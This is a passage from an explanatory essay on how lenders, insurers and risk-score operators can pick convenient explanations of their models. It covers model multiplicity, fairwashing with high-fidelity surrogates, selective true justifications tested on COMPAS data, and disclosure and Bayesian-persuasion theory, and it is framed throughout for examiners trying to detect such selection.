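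An invented example shows what the range can reveal. Suppose the outcome equals a suspect feature $s$ plus random noise, and the bank also has a stand-in $t$ that is correlated with $s$. Both features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 1, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $s$ and $t$. The bank can use any model that predicts

$$(1-w)\,s + w\,t$$

with $w$ between 0 and 1. If loss is the average squared error, a model's loss is $1 + 2(1-\rho)w^2$ on the original data and $3 - 2(1+\rho)w + 2w^2$ after scrambling $s$. The best model uses only $s$ and has a loss of 1. With a tolerance of 2%, the bank can increase $w$ until the loss reaches 1.02.

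| Correlation between $s$ and $t$ | Largest weight on the stand-in | Lowest reliance on $s$ | Highest reliance on $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 2.56 | 3.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.96 | 3.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.62 | 3.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

With a correlation of 0.50, every accurate model of this type relies heavily on the suspect feature. If the bank's explanation shows no reliance on it, either the explanation is wrong or the model is less accurate than it could be. With a correlation of 0.99, the bank can drop the suspect feature and stay within the tolerance. An explanation that shows no reliance is then easy to obtain and is weak evidence of how the bank treats people. But a bank that uses the feature can no longer argue that accuracy requires it.

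Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They had no access to the model, so they took a broad class of models that could predict its scores and calculated how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score, though these features may have some influence. This conclusion assumes that at least one of the accurate models relies on them as much as COMPAS does.

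The range depends on the tolerance and the type of model, so an overseer who lets the bank set these gives the bank back some of its freedom. The range can also be hard to calculate. Fisher and colleagues provided methods for linear models and some that are more flexible, but left the problem open for neural networks.

Sharma and colleagues suggest a rougher alternative for an examiner with access to the raw data. The examiner trains many plausible models, records the attribution each gives the suspect feature, and compares the bank's figure with the results. A figure far from the rest is a reason to ask how the bank chose its model, but it doesn't prove wrongdoing, because one honest bank in twenty would fall in the most extreme 5% by chance. The examiner's models may also differ from those a bank would realistically consider.

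Overseers can also use multiplicity to demand a better model. Dai and colleagues describe how this works under the US doctrine of disparate impact, which covers credit, housing and employment. A lender that approves one group less often than another can argue that its model is a business necessity, but it may still be liable if someone shows that a less discriminatory model would serve the business as well. Because so many accurate models exist, legal scholars have proposed requiring lenders to search for less discriminatory ones themselves. Dai and colleagues found that deliberately searching the Rashomon set produces a much fairer model than choosing from it at random.

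A lender may therefore have a good reason to try hundreds of models, but how it chooses between them matters. If it looks for the smallest gap in approval rates, an examiner can measure whether the gap has narrowed. A lender that looks instead for the smallest attribution to ethnicity may end up with something like the branch model, which has a clean explanation but leaves the gap unchanged.

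## Surrogate rules and true statements picked to defend decisions

A bank can leave its model unchanged and show people something simpler in its place. It can offer a surrogate, such as a short list of rules that imitates the model, or a true statement about past borrowers that makes a decision look reasonable, even if that fact played no part in the decision. Someone given the explanation can check the rules against the model's decisions and the statement against the records, but both can pass these checks even if the model discriminates.

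### What fidelity leaves out

The fidelity of a surrogate $g$, its rate of agreement with the original model $f$ over $n$ cases, is

$$\text{fidelity}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\bigr]$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two models make the same decision about case $x_i$ and 0 if they don't, so every disagreement counts the same, no matter who the case is about.

In an invented example, a bank has 900 applicants from a majority group and 100 from a minority. Its model approves 60% of the majority and 40% of the minority. Two surrogates each differ from the model on 20 of the 1,000 applicants, so both have 98% fidelity.

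| | Majority approved | Minority approved | Gap in approval rates | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's model | 540 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 20 points | |
| Surrogate whose disagreements cancel out | 540 (60%) | 40 (40%) | 20 points | 98% |
| Surrogate that approves 20 more minority applicants | 540 (60%) | 60 (60%) | None | 98% |

The first surrogate approves ten people the model refused and refuses ten the model approved, and within each group the two kinds of error are equal in number. The second matches the model for everyone in the majority, but approves 20 of the 60 minority applicants whom the model refused. An examiner who knows only that fidelity is 98% can't tell which kind of surrogate the bank has sent.

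Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, prove the general relationship. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let $r$ be the average of $g(x) - f(x)$ within a group. Then

$$\text{gap}(g) - \text{gap}(f) = r_{\text{majority}} - r_{\text{minority}}$$

For the second surrogate, $r$ is 0 for the majority and $20/100 = 0.2$ for the minority, so the gap falls by 20 points. By the same arithmetic, the lowest disagreement rate that can hide a gap completely is the gap multiplied by the smaller group's share of applicants. Hiding a 20-point gap takes disagreement on 10% of cases if the groups are equal in size, but only 2% if the minority is a tenth of applicants. The smaller a group is, therefore, the less assurance high fidelity gives that the surrogate accurately shows how that group is treated.

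Surrogates can also be less accurate for one group without anyone intending it. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted ordinary surrogates to models on four datasets. When they used LIME to explain a neural network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity was 21 percentage points below average for the racial group where it was lowest. On US census data, fidelity differed by 21 points between men and women. Unequal fidelity doesn't always change the gap between groups that a surrogate shows. In the census case, the average errors for men and women differed by less than one point when overestimates counted as positive and underestimates as negative.

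A surrogate with perfect fidelity makes the same decisions as the model, so it must show the same gap in approval rates, but it can still hide which features the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove this in *How do I fool you?* with two features that always have the same value, where the model uses the forbidden one and the surrogate uses the other. For example, if everyone from certain postcodes applied through one branch, and nobody else did, a rule about that branch would reproduce every decision of a model that penalises those postcodes.

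### How far fairwashing extends

In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues measured how often a provider could find a misleading surrogate of this kind. They had used the name "fairwashing" in *Fairwashing* (2019) for explaining a model with a high-fidelity surrogate that is significantly fairer than the model itself. In the 2021 paper, they looked for simple surrogates with at most half the model's unfairness, by four different measures. The table shows the fidelity these surrogates could keep, next to the original gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

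| Prediction task | Gap in the original models | Fidelity of surrogates at most half as unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 16–17 points | Above 92% |
| Response to bank marketing | 9–10 points | Above 96% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS data) | 24–28 points | Above 81% |
| Credit card default | 2–3 points | Above 90% |

Halving the 3-point gap in the credit card data hid very little, so that result is less alarming than it looks. On the COMPAS data, the surrogates hid 12 points or more but could disagree with the model on nearly one decision in five. Surrogates fitted for fidelity alone did not agree with the model much more often, so low agreement would not by itself expose the provider.

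Aïvodji and colleagues found that surrogates designed to look fair for one set of people had similar fidelity and apparent fairness when tested on people whose data had not been used to fit them. Many surrogates also worked for models they had not been fitted to. One surrogate for a neural network matched its decisions in 95% of cases and those of three other types of model in 93% to 95%. A bank could therefore update its model and keep using the old surrogate, and an examiner who waited for fidelity to drop would usually miss the problem.

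Fairwashing fails when every high-fidelity surrogate is about as unfair as the model. To find out when this happens, Aïvodji and colleagues calculated the range of unfairness among surrogates at each level of fidelity. The range was wider for the income data than for COMPAS, so misleading surrogates were easier to find for the income data. An examiner could use the same calculation to decide how strong the evidence from a fair-looking surrogate is. If even the fairest surrogate with 95% fidelity has most of the model's gap, a bank that presents one with 95% fidelity and no gap has made an error or lied. If many surrogates with 95% fidelity have no gap, the bank's surrogate is very weak evidence that the model is fair.

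### Comparing agreement group by group

In the worked example, an examiner could expose the second surrogate by calculating its fidelity separately for each group, which gives 100% for the majority and 80% for the minority. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues turn this idea into a test in *Washing The Unwashable*. For each group, they calculate $T$, the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and $F$, the share of the model's refusals that the surrogate approves. If these rates differ too much between the groups, the test flags the surrogate.

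But a surrogate can understate unfairness even when the rates don't differ. If both groups have the same $T$ and $F$, it follows from their analysis that

$$\text{gap}(g) = (T - F) \times \text{gap}(f)$$

With $T$ at 95% and $F$ at 5%, a real gap of 20 points appears as 18. An honest bank can therefore send a surrogate that looks somewhat fairer than its model.

The test's results also depend heavily on how large a difference it tolerates. For one model of the COMPAS data with a 21-point gap, Shamsabadi and colleagues found that a company that knew about the test could still present a surrogate with no gap if the tolerance was 0.2 on their scale. At a tolerance of 0.1, the smallest gap it could show was about 11 points. A stricter tolerance would let companies hide less, but it would also flag honest providers, because ordinary surrogates can be uneven too.

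To run the test, an examiner needs the model's decisions for members of each group. Those decisions are enough to calculate the approval rates of 60% and 40% directly, without a surrogate, so the test is more useful for showing that a bank's explanation was misleading than for discovering that its model discriminates.

### Whether surrogates persuade people

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how people who know the field react to misleading surrogates. They asked 47 law students, all with some knowledge of bail decisions, which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider earlier jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, along with three surrogates with fidelities between 97% and 99%. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one surrogate, assigned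 at random, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9% |
| First surrogate | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Second surrogate | No | No | 70% |
| Third surrogate | No | Yes | 88% |

Each row has only about ten students, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between the top two rows and the bottom two. The students' written reasons were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. They reacted this way even though the instructions warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

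People may be harder to sway when they can judge the answer for themselves. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (*My, my, how can I resist you?*) gave people bogus explanations of an AI's predictions about which Eurovision songs had won, and found that participants tended to follow their own intuition. A law student may have opinions about bail but can't intuit what is inside a particular model.

### True statements about past cases

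Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, studied justifications that don't imitate the model. In their scenario, a system labels a defendant as having a high or low risk of reoffending, and its operator must give a reason that the defendant can verify. The reason compares people like the defendant with everyone in past records. For example, the operator might point out that people with a felony charge and several earlier convictions reoffend significantly more often than average.

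A usable justification could mention at most two features, or three in a second run. It had to match the defendant's details, support the label and pass a significance test on public records. It could mention the charge and earlier convictions, but not race, sex or age, because a reason based on those would look discriminatory.

Zhou and Joachims used the COMPAS records that the news organisation ProPublica published on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. After they removed unsuitable cases, 6,172 people remained. They used 4,937 as the public records and the other 1,235 as test cases whose labels the operator had to defend.

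They tried four decision systems. The original system used COMPAS's own labels, and a perfect one labelled people by whether they actually reoffended within two years. An intentionally racist system ranked defendants by race alone, and a random one ignored everything about them. The racist and random systems labelled the same proportion of people high-risk as the original did. With up to two features, the results were:

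| System | Cases with justifications for either label | Cases with justifications only for the label given | Cases with justifications only for the opposite label | Decisions the operator could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91.49% |
| Racist | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88.17% |
| Perfect | 846 | 286 | 103 | 91.65% |
| Random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83.23% |

The operator could defend either label for 846 people, or 68.5% of the test cases. This number is the same in every row because the available justifications depend on a person's record, not on the label the system chose. The systems differ only on the remaining 389 cases. A third feature raised the number of people with justifications for either label only to 850, and the racist system's total only to 88.34%.

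These results give the evidential weight of learning that a valid justification exists. Suppose the original system is acceptable and the racist one is not. The weight is then

$$\frac{0.9149}{0.8817} \approx 1.04$$

An examiner who was 70% confident that the system was acceptable should now be about 71% confident. ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, but treating the perfect system as the acceptable one instead of COMPAS gives the same weight. A missing justification would be somewhat more informative. Its weight is 8.51% divided by 11.83%, or 0.72, which would lower the examiner's confidence from 70% to about 63%.

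The random system had the fewest justifiable decisions, although it ignored race. The share of justifiable decisions mainly reflects how well a system's labels match patterns in criminal records, and in these data, labels based on race matched those patterns better than random labels did. A low share is therefore not a reliable sign of discrimination.

### What people gain by pooling their explanations

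Defendants who compare their justifications may find contradictions. One may learn that people with a certain record reoffend more often than average, while another with the same record has a low-risk label. In Zhou and Joachims's second scenario, everyone can see all the cases, decisions and justifications. The operator now has to give each person a single justification, and tries to choose the one that conflicts least with the system's other decisions.

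Zhou and Joachims measured the contradictions in several ways. The most revealing measure was sufficiency:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\;\Pr_{x' \in F_{e(x)}}\bigl[f(x') = f(x)\bigr]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the decision about person $x$, and $e(x)$ is the justification that person received. The set $F_{e(x)}$ contains everyone whose details fit the justification, including people who received a different one. A sufficiency of 0.67 means that, on average, a third of the people who fit a justification got the opposite decision.

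The table gives the results for justifications with up to three features. In the last column, auditors write their own justifications and may mention race.

| System | Sufficiency of the operator's justifications | Sufficiency when auditors may mention race |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Racist | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Perfect | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Contradictions are common for every system, including the perfect one, because no short description of a criminal record separates everyone who reoffends from everyone who doesn't. The racist system scores only 0.05 lower than the original. These figures leave out decisions for which the operator had no supporting justification. When the operator had to give a justification in every case, even one that supported the opposite decision, the difference was about the same.

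An auditor who finds a sufficiency of 0.62 therefore can't tell whether the operator is hiding its use of race or giving simple reasons for complicated decisions. Zhou and Joachims found no intuitive threshold separating the two cases. Knowing that the original system scores 0.67 wouldn't be enough to tell them apart either, since an honest system that predicted less accurately could also score 0.62.

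The auditors' own justifications gave the clearest sign of the racist system. Allowing them to mention race raised sufficiency from 0.62 to 0.92 for that system and by less than 0.02 for the others. But this comparison doesn't use the operator's justifications. It needs only the decisions and the details of the cases, including each person's race. The auditors also have to suspect race already. A system that used race as one factor among many would probably produce a much smaller rise, and a small rise doesn't show whether a system used race, because even the perfect system had one.

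Recipients who pool their explanations can sometimes expose a false claim about the model. In an example based on one from Hinns and colleagues, a bank claims to use a linear score. One applicant learns that a higher income would have secured the loan, while another learns that a lower income would have. No linear score could produce both explanations, because raising income always changes such a score in the same direction. This check works only if the bank has committed itself to a simple type of model. When recipients have only the explanations, Hinns and colleagues consider it practically infeasible to detect that the provider picked those explanations.

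Pooling more cases helps if the provider has also stated its procedure. In another of their examples, a provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, relationship or marital status. None of the first ten cases showed a discrepancy, but in eight of the first 100, the stated procedure should have produced a different counterfactual.

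### Demanding more than one true statement

A defendant could reasonably object that one significant comparison isn't enough to justify a decision. Someone who runs 1,000 tests at the usual 5% level can expect about 50 significant results even if there are no real differences. Zhou and Joachims used a stricter criterion but did not correct for the number of comparisons, because a person who receives one justification can't know how many others the operator tried. A regulator could solve this by requiring a correction based on every combination of features that the rules allow.

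A correction for multiple comparisons would remove justifications that hold only by luck, but many others could survive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 45% of the 5,000 people in the records reoffended. The rate was 30% among the 1,500 people with no earlier convictions and 58% among the 600 who faced a particular charge. A defendant with that charge and no earlier convictions belongs to both groups, so the operator can cite one rate or the other to defend either label. Both patterns are real and would survive the correction. Even the smaller difference from the overall rate, 13 percentage points, is more than six standard errors, and a correction for 10,000 comparisons would require only about 4.6. Zhou and Joachims don't report how many of the 846 cases would keep justifications for both labels after a correction.

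A stronger rule would require each justification to bind the operator in every case it fits. If one defendant gets a high-risk label because of a felony charge and two earlier convictions, everyone else with that record must get the same label. Sufficiency would then have to be 1, but even the perfect system reached only 0.67. An operator that had to give short reasons could therefore comply only by deciding with short rules, which amounts to using the readable model that Bordt and colleagues recommend. If exceptions were allowed, the operator could keep a more complicated model, but it could also use them to regain much of its freedom to choose. A binding rule could also refer to a stand-in for race, although anyone with the records could calculate its effect on each group.

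Recipients could also ask for different explanations. A defendant might request the best true statement in favour of the opposite label. With the original system's labels, the operator would have to supply one in 951 of the 1,235 cases, made up of 846 with justifications for both labels and 105 with justifications only for the opposite one. Lakkaraju and Bastani tried a version of this with the six law students who had not taken part in their main experiment. These students could explore several explanations of the same bail model and ask how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model, which is much closer to the 9% among students who saw the model itself than to the 88% among those who saw the most persuasive surrogate. Six people are too few for a reliable estimate, and the students were questioning an honest tool. A defendant may not have one if the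 operator also controls the answers.

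## What disclosure theory predicts when the explainer has an interest

The examples so far have assumed how often a provider picks a convenient explanation. Economists who study disclosure try to derive that frequency from what the provider wants and what the recipient will believe. Their models have a sender, who knows something, and a receiver, who makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, and the receiver interprets each message by Bayes' rule, knowing what the sender wants. Here the sender is a bank, and the receiver is an examiner who decides whether to approve its model.

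The classical models differ mainly in what keeps the sender honest. In some, the examiner can check every statement the bank makes. In others, the examiner can check none of them, and in a third group, the bank commits to a test before it knows the result.

### Statements the examiner can check

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks what a seller will reveal if they can be vague or stay silent but can't lie. In one example, buyers can see that a box holds at most 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. If the seller promises at least six on the label, buyers should assume there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should assume the box is empty. So even a monopolist does best to state the exact number.

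The same reasoning can apply to a bank. Suppose its model subtracts 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 points from applicants in certain postcodes, and the examiner considers these penalties equally likely. The bank has run a test that measures the penalty. It can keep the result to itself but can't misreport it, and it wants the examiner's estimate to be as low as possible. Economists call what follows unravelling:

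| Penalties that silent banks might have | Examiner's estimate for a silent bank | Banks that would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 10 | Those with 0 or 5 |
| 10, 15 or 20 | 15 | Those with 10 |
| 15 or 20 | 17.5 | Those with 15 |
| 20 | 20 | None |

A bank that expects the examiner to reason this way discloses its result immediately, unless it has the worst possible result. In that case, the examiner can infer the result from the bank's silence.

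Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version. Let $\theta$ be a bank's penalty and $e(\theta)$ the examiner's estimate after hearing from that bank. Every bank can disclose its exact penalty, so none will accept a higher estimate, and $e(\theta) \le \theta$ for every bank. But an examiner who follows Bayes' rule is right on average, so the estimates and the penalties have the same mean. Since no estimate exceeds the true penalty, the means can be equal only if $e(\theta) = \theta$ for every bank.

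Grossman shows that when a fact is too costly to check at the time of sale, a seller can instead offer a warranty against something easy to observe later, such as a car breaking down. He also shows that buyers should distrust a seller who offers less than full cover. A bank could similarly promise compensation if a later audit finds that changing an applicant's ethnicity changes the bank's decisions. A bank that knew its model was sound would lose little by making this promise.

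### When silence has an innocent explanation

Unravelling requires the examiner to know what the bank could have disclosed. In Milgrom's model, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers nevertheless withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation, from *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988), is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news, so some managers can hide bad news.

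To see how much this matters, suppose half of all banks have never run the postcode test, whatever their models are like. Their average penalty is 10. In equilibrium, tested banks with penalties of 0, 5 or 10 disclose them, and those with 15 or 20 stay silent. Each penalty accounts for a tenth of all banks, so the examiner's estimate for a silent bank is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 15 + 0.1 \times 20}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} = \frac{8.5}{0.7} \approx 12.1$$

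A bank with a penalty of 10 would rather disclose it than have the examiner assume 12.1, but a bank with a penalty of 20 gains from silence because the examiner then assumes it is only slightly worse than average. Banks with a penalty of 15 start to disclose only when the examiner believes that more than five in six banks have run the test. Banks with a penalty of 20 never disclose as long as a silent bank might have no result.

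A bank could also have run the test and learned nothing. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's test occasionally gives an inconclusive result. The seller announces high quality and stays silent about low quality, so buyers can't tell whether silence means low quality or an inconclusive test. Disclosure may also be costly. Smith covers this case in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, alongside the problem of managers who may have no news. A bank has a legitimate reason to stay silent if explaining its model would reveal a trade secret, but a bank with a bad model can give the same reason.

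Post-hoc explanations add a further difficulty because the examiner rarely knows how many the bank could have sent. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only $k$ of a seller's $N$ facts. The seller reports the $k$ most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the worst of those. An examiner could interpret a bank's explanations in the same way, but would learn little without knowing $N$. For example, three clean explanations would be reassuring if the bank had only four to choose from, but not if it had 400.

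Unravelling also requires that good banks can disclose something bad banks can't copy. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020), in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*, describe a woman whose bank refuses her a loan on an income of €50,000 and truthfully tells her that €100,000 would have been enough. She would also have got the loan on her actual income if she had been a man, but a bank that ignored sex could have given her the same explanation.

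However, a bank whose decision depended on her sex could not truthfully add that it would have refused a man with the same details. If applicants came to expect that statement and someone could check it, leaving it out would count against the bank. A letter can't include such a statement for every feature that might worry someone, so a regulator would have to decide which statements applicants should expect.

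### Statements nobody can check

An examiner often can't verify what a provider tells them, for example that its engineers looked for bias and found none. Economists call such messages cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in. How many ranges there can be depends on how closely the two parties' interests match.

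In *Lecture 4*, Wolitzky (2024) works through a standard version that fits an internal audit. Suppose an auditor at the bank decides what share of applications a new model may handle without human review. The right share depends on how reliable the model is, which only the development team knows. The auditor considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely to be right. The team always wants a share 10 percentage points higher than the auditor would choose with the same knowledge.

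The team can't credibly report an exact figure. If the auditor believed the figure, the team would add 10 points, and if the auditor subtracted 10 to compensate, the team would add 20. But the team can credibly report whether the right share is above or below 30%. The auditor then allows 65% or 15%, the midpoints of the two ranges. A team that knows the right share is 30% wants 40%, which is equally far from both, so it has no preference between them. Teams with less reliable models prefer 15% and teams with more reliable ones prefer 65%, so none of them has a reason to lie.

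More generally, let $b$ be the gap between what the two parties want, as a fraction of the whole scale. Each range has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it. With $N$ ranges, the extra widths add up to $2bN(N-1)$, which has to fit within the scale:

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

A gap of 1 point allows up to seven ranges, a gap of 5 points up to three, and a gap of 10 points up to two. With a gap of 25 points or more, the team can't tell the auditor anything useful. Even when informative reports are possible, there is also an equilibrium in which the auditor ignores the team's reports.

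A bank that wants approval whatever its model is like shares no interest with the examiner in the approval decision. If some wording made approval more likely, every bank would use it, so it would carry no information. Wolitzky gives this as a case in which every equilibrium is uninformative.

A sender who always wants a sale can sometimes be believed about which product is better. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so it has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A company with two diagnostic models could advise a hospital in the same way. But Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, and a company that earned slightly more from one model would probably recommend that one.

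*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the extremes of a continuum, and fines for lying put a provider somewhere between them. A large enough fine can make a bank's statements nearly as reliable as ones the examiner can check, but it does not make them less selective.

### Committing to a test in advance

A bank may do better still if it designs the test before it knows the result and can't hide the result afterwards. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses which witnesses to call and forensic tests to order, and must report everything to the judge. The judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor can still get 60% of defendants convicted.

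Now suppose that 30% of models comply with the rules and that the examiner approves a model if it is at least 50% likely to comply. The bank's best procedure gives a clean explanation for every compliant model and for a share $x$ of non-compliant ones. The examiner approves after a clean explanation if

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7x} \ge 0.5, \quad\text{or}\quad x \le \frac{3}{7}$$

The bank chooses 3/7 and wins approval with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 3/7 = 0.6$. It might get close to that share by proposing that explanations list only features whose attributions exceed a cut-off. The examiner knows why the bank chose this procedure and knows that half of the models with clean explanations don't comply, but can't do better by refusing all models with clean explanations.

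The table compares this with the other two situations:

| What the bank can do | Compliant models approved | Non-compliant models approved | Approval rate | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make statements nobody can check | None | None | 0% | 70% |
| Withhold or disclose a conclusive test that it is known to have run | All | None | 30% | 100% |
| Design the test and commit to publishing the result | All | 3 in 7 | 60% | 70% |

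In the last row, the examiner makes the right decision 70% of the time, which is no better than refusing everyone, so all the benefit of the explanation goes to the bank. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender can't gain more through any other form of communication, so 60% is the most an interested bank can achieve against an examiner who reasons correctly.

If the examiner starts with a probability $p$ that the model complies and requires a higher probability $t$ to approve it, the approval rate is $p/t$. When the examiner starts at 30%, requiring 90% instead of 50% forces the bank to choose a much stricter procedure, which clears only one in 21 non-compliant models and a third of all models. An examiner who starts at 70% and requires only 50% would approve the model without any explanation, so the bank does best to reveal nothing.

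Kamenica and Gentzkow give clinical trials as a clear example of commitment, because researchers must register the design before they enrol patients. The search plans that Chou and colleagues recommend for models would work similarly. Registration stops the bank from choosing a test after seeing the results, but the bank can still register a lenient test unless the regulator sets the procedure. Letting the bank conceal the result does not change the outcome if the examiner knows which test the bank ran and can verify whatever it discloses, because the examiner can then infer a bad result from silence.

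Commitment can also come from repeated dealings. Dughmi and Xu (2016) note in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* that a sender who expects many future dealings may stick to a policy to protect its credibility. A regulator who sees thousands of a bank's explanations could notice if the share of clean ones rose above what the announced procedure should produce.

An examiner may only partly trust the lender to follow its announced procedure. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a central bank that sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, and investors can't tell which. Suppose the lender follows its procedure with probability $c$ and otherwise sends a clean explanation whether or not the model complies. Even with a perfect procedure, a share $1-c$ of non-compliant models then gets a clean explanation, and the examiner will approve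 only if that share is at most 3/7. If $c$ is below 4/7 (about 57%), no procedure can win approval. If $c$ is only just above that, the lender has to announce a nearly perfect procedure to reach its 60%.

### Why a damaging explanation counts for more

In the example with commitment, an explanation that points to a forbidden feature proves that the model doesn't comply, because the bank would gain nothing from a procedure that sometimes incriminated compliant models. A clean explanation is only $1/(3/7) \approx 2.3$ times as likely to come from a compliant model as from a noncompliant one, which is just enough to raise the probability of compliance from 30% to 50%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this pattern is general. A receiver who takes the action the sender likes least is certain that it is right, while a receiver whom the sender persuades to do something else is usually indifferent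 between that action and another.

The asymmetry also follows from Bayes' rule alone. The examiner's confidence after each possible explanation, weighted by how likely that explanation is, has to average out to their initial confidence. In the example, $0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.3$. So if the examiner starts with confidence $p$ and expects a clean explanation with probability $c$, then

$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{clean}) \le \frac{p}{c}$$

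An examiner who is 70% confident and expects a clean explanation 95% of the time can't end up more than about 74% confident after receiving one, however the bank produced it. A damaging explanation can change the examiner's mind more when they consider it less likely.

Real explanation methods make mistakes, so a damaging result is rarely conclusive, but selection by the provider strengthens it. Take the earlier example of a method that gives a clean result for 90% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones. A bank that stops at the first clean result sends a damaging explanation only if all $k$ of its tries fail. If the tries are independent, the weight of that explanation is

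$$\left(\frac{0.1}{0.8}\right)^k = \left(\frac{1}{8}\right)^k$$

A damaging explanation lowers the examiner's confidence from 70% to 23% after one try, and from 70% to about 4% after two. However, the second try makes a clean explanation weaker evidence. Both effects of the second try are smaller if the tries are correlated.

An examiner can't rely on receiving evidence like this, because the bank will avoid producing or sending it. US prosecutors present a similar problem, and in *Brady v. Maryland* the Supreme Court held that they must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that prosecutors who want convictions will volunteer evidence of guilt anyway, so under this duty they should end up disclosing both kinds. Banks will likewise send clean explanations unprompted, so a duty to disclose would mainly need to cover the damaging ones.

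An admission is strong evidence only if it really goes against the provider's interest. A bank might admit that its model gives slightly too much weight to short credit histories to seem frank or to draw attention away from any use of ethnicity. Whether an explanation is damaging depends on who receives it. "Low income" might disappoint an applicant, but it suits a bank that wants to avoid a discrimination claim.

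### Models built for AI explanations

Researchers have applied these ideas to the advice that lenders and insurers give their customers. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender that keeps its scoring rule secret but recommends something an applicant could do to improve their chances. Before training the model, the lender announces how it will choose recommendations. The recommendation must be credible, meaning that the applicant expects to do at least as well by following it as by doing anything else.

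An invented example shows how this resembles the case of the examiner. A loan is worth £2,000 to an applicant, and paying off an old debt early would cost them £1,000. They will pay it off if they think this has at least a 50% chance of securing the loan, but they initially put the chance at 30%. The lender wants the debt paid off either way. Its best policy is to recommend early repayment whenever it would secure the loan and in 3/7 of the cases where it wouldn't. Then 60% of applicants pay off the debt, and half of those still don't get the loan.

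Harris and colleagues show that applicants are never worse off on average for receiving such recommendations, and that the lender can be much better off. In the example, applicants break even on average, because half of those who follow the advice gain £1,000 and the other half lose £1,000. They would have done better if the lender had revealed its rule, since only the 30% who could benefit would have paid. Harris and colleagues assume that the lender keeps to its announced policy and that applicants know this policy, including the 3/7. They don't assume that every recommendation will work.

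*Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2026) instead considers customers who assume a surrogate is accurate. Suppose an insurer quotes a driver £900, and its surrogate predicts that a £120 driving monitor would reduce the quote to £700. The insurer's real model would reduce it only to £850. If the driver buys the monitor, they save £50 on the premium and end up £70 worse off.

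Let $g$ be the real model, $f$ the surrogate and $x_0$ the customer's current details. Vo and colleagues prove that a surrogate can be safe for every customer, whatever their costs, only if

$$f(x_0) - f(x) \le g(x_0) - g(x)$$

for every change $x$ that would really lower the price. In other words, the surrogate must never overstate a saving. LIME and SHAP don't guarantee this. A safer alternative is to recommend a specific change and state the price the real model would then give. The driver could see that £850 plus £120 is more than £900, and would keep their money.

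This approach requires the insurer to state the new price truthfully but lets it choose which change to recommend. Vo and colleagues show that the insurer can use its recommendations to bring about any response that leaves customers no worse off than doing nothing. It can therefore recommend the most profitable of these responses. A driver who gets a true and useful recommendation still doesn't know whether the original price was discriminatory.

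Competition might give companies a reason to explain more. *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models two firms that choose how much to explain, then the quality of their products, then their prices. Customers value explanations, but some care more about quality than others do. A policymaker sets a level of explanation and decides whether it is mandatory.

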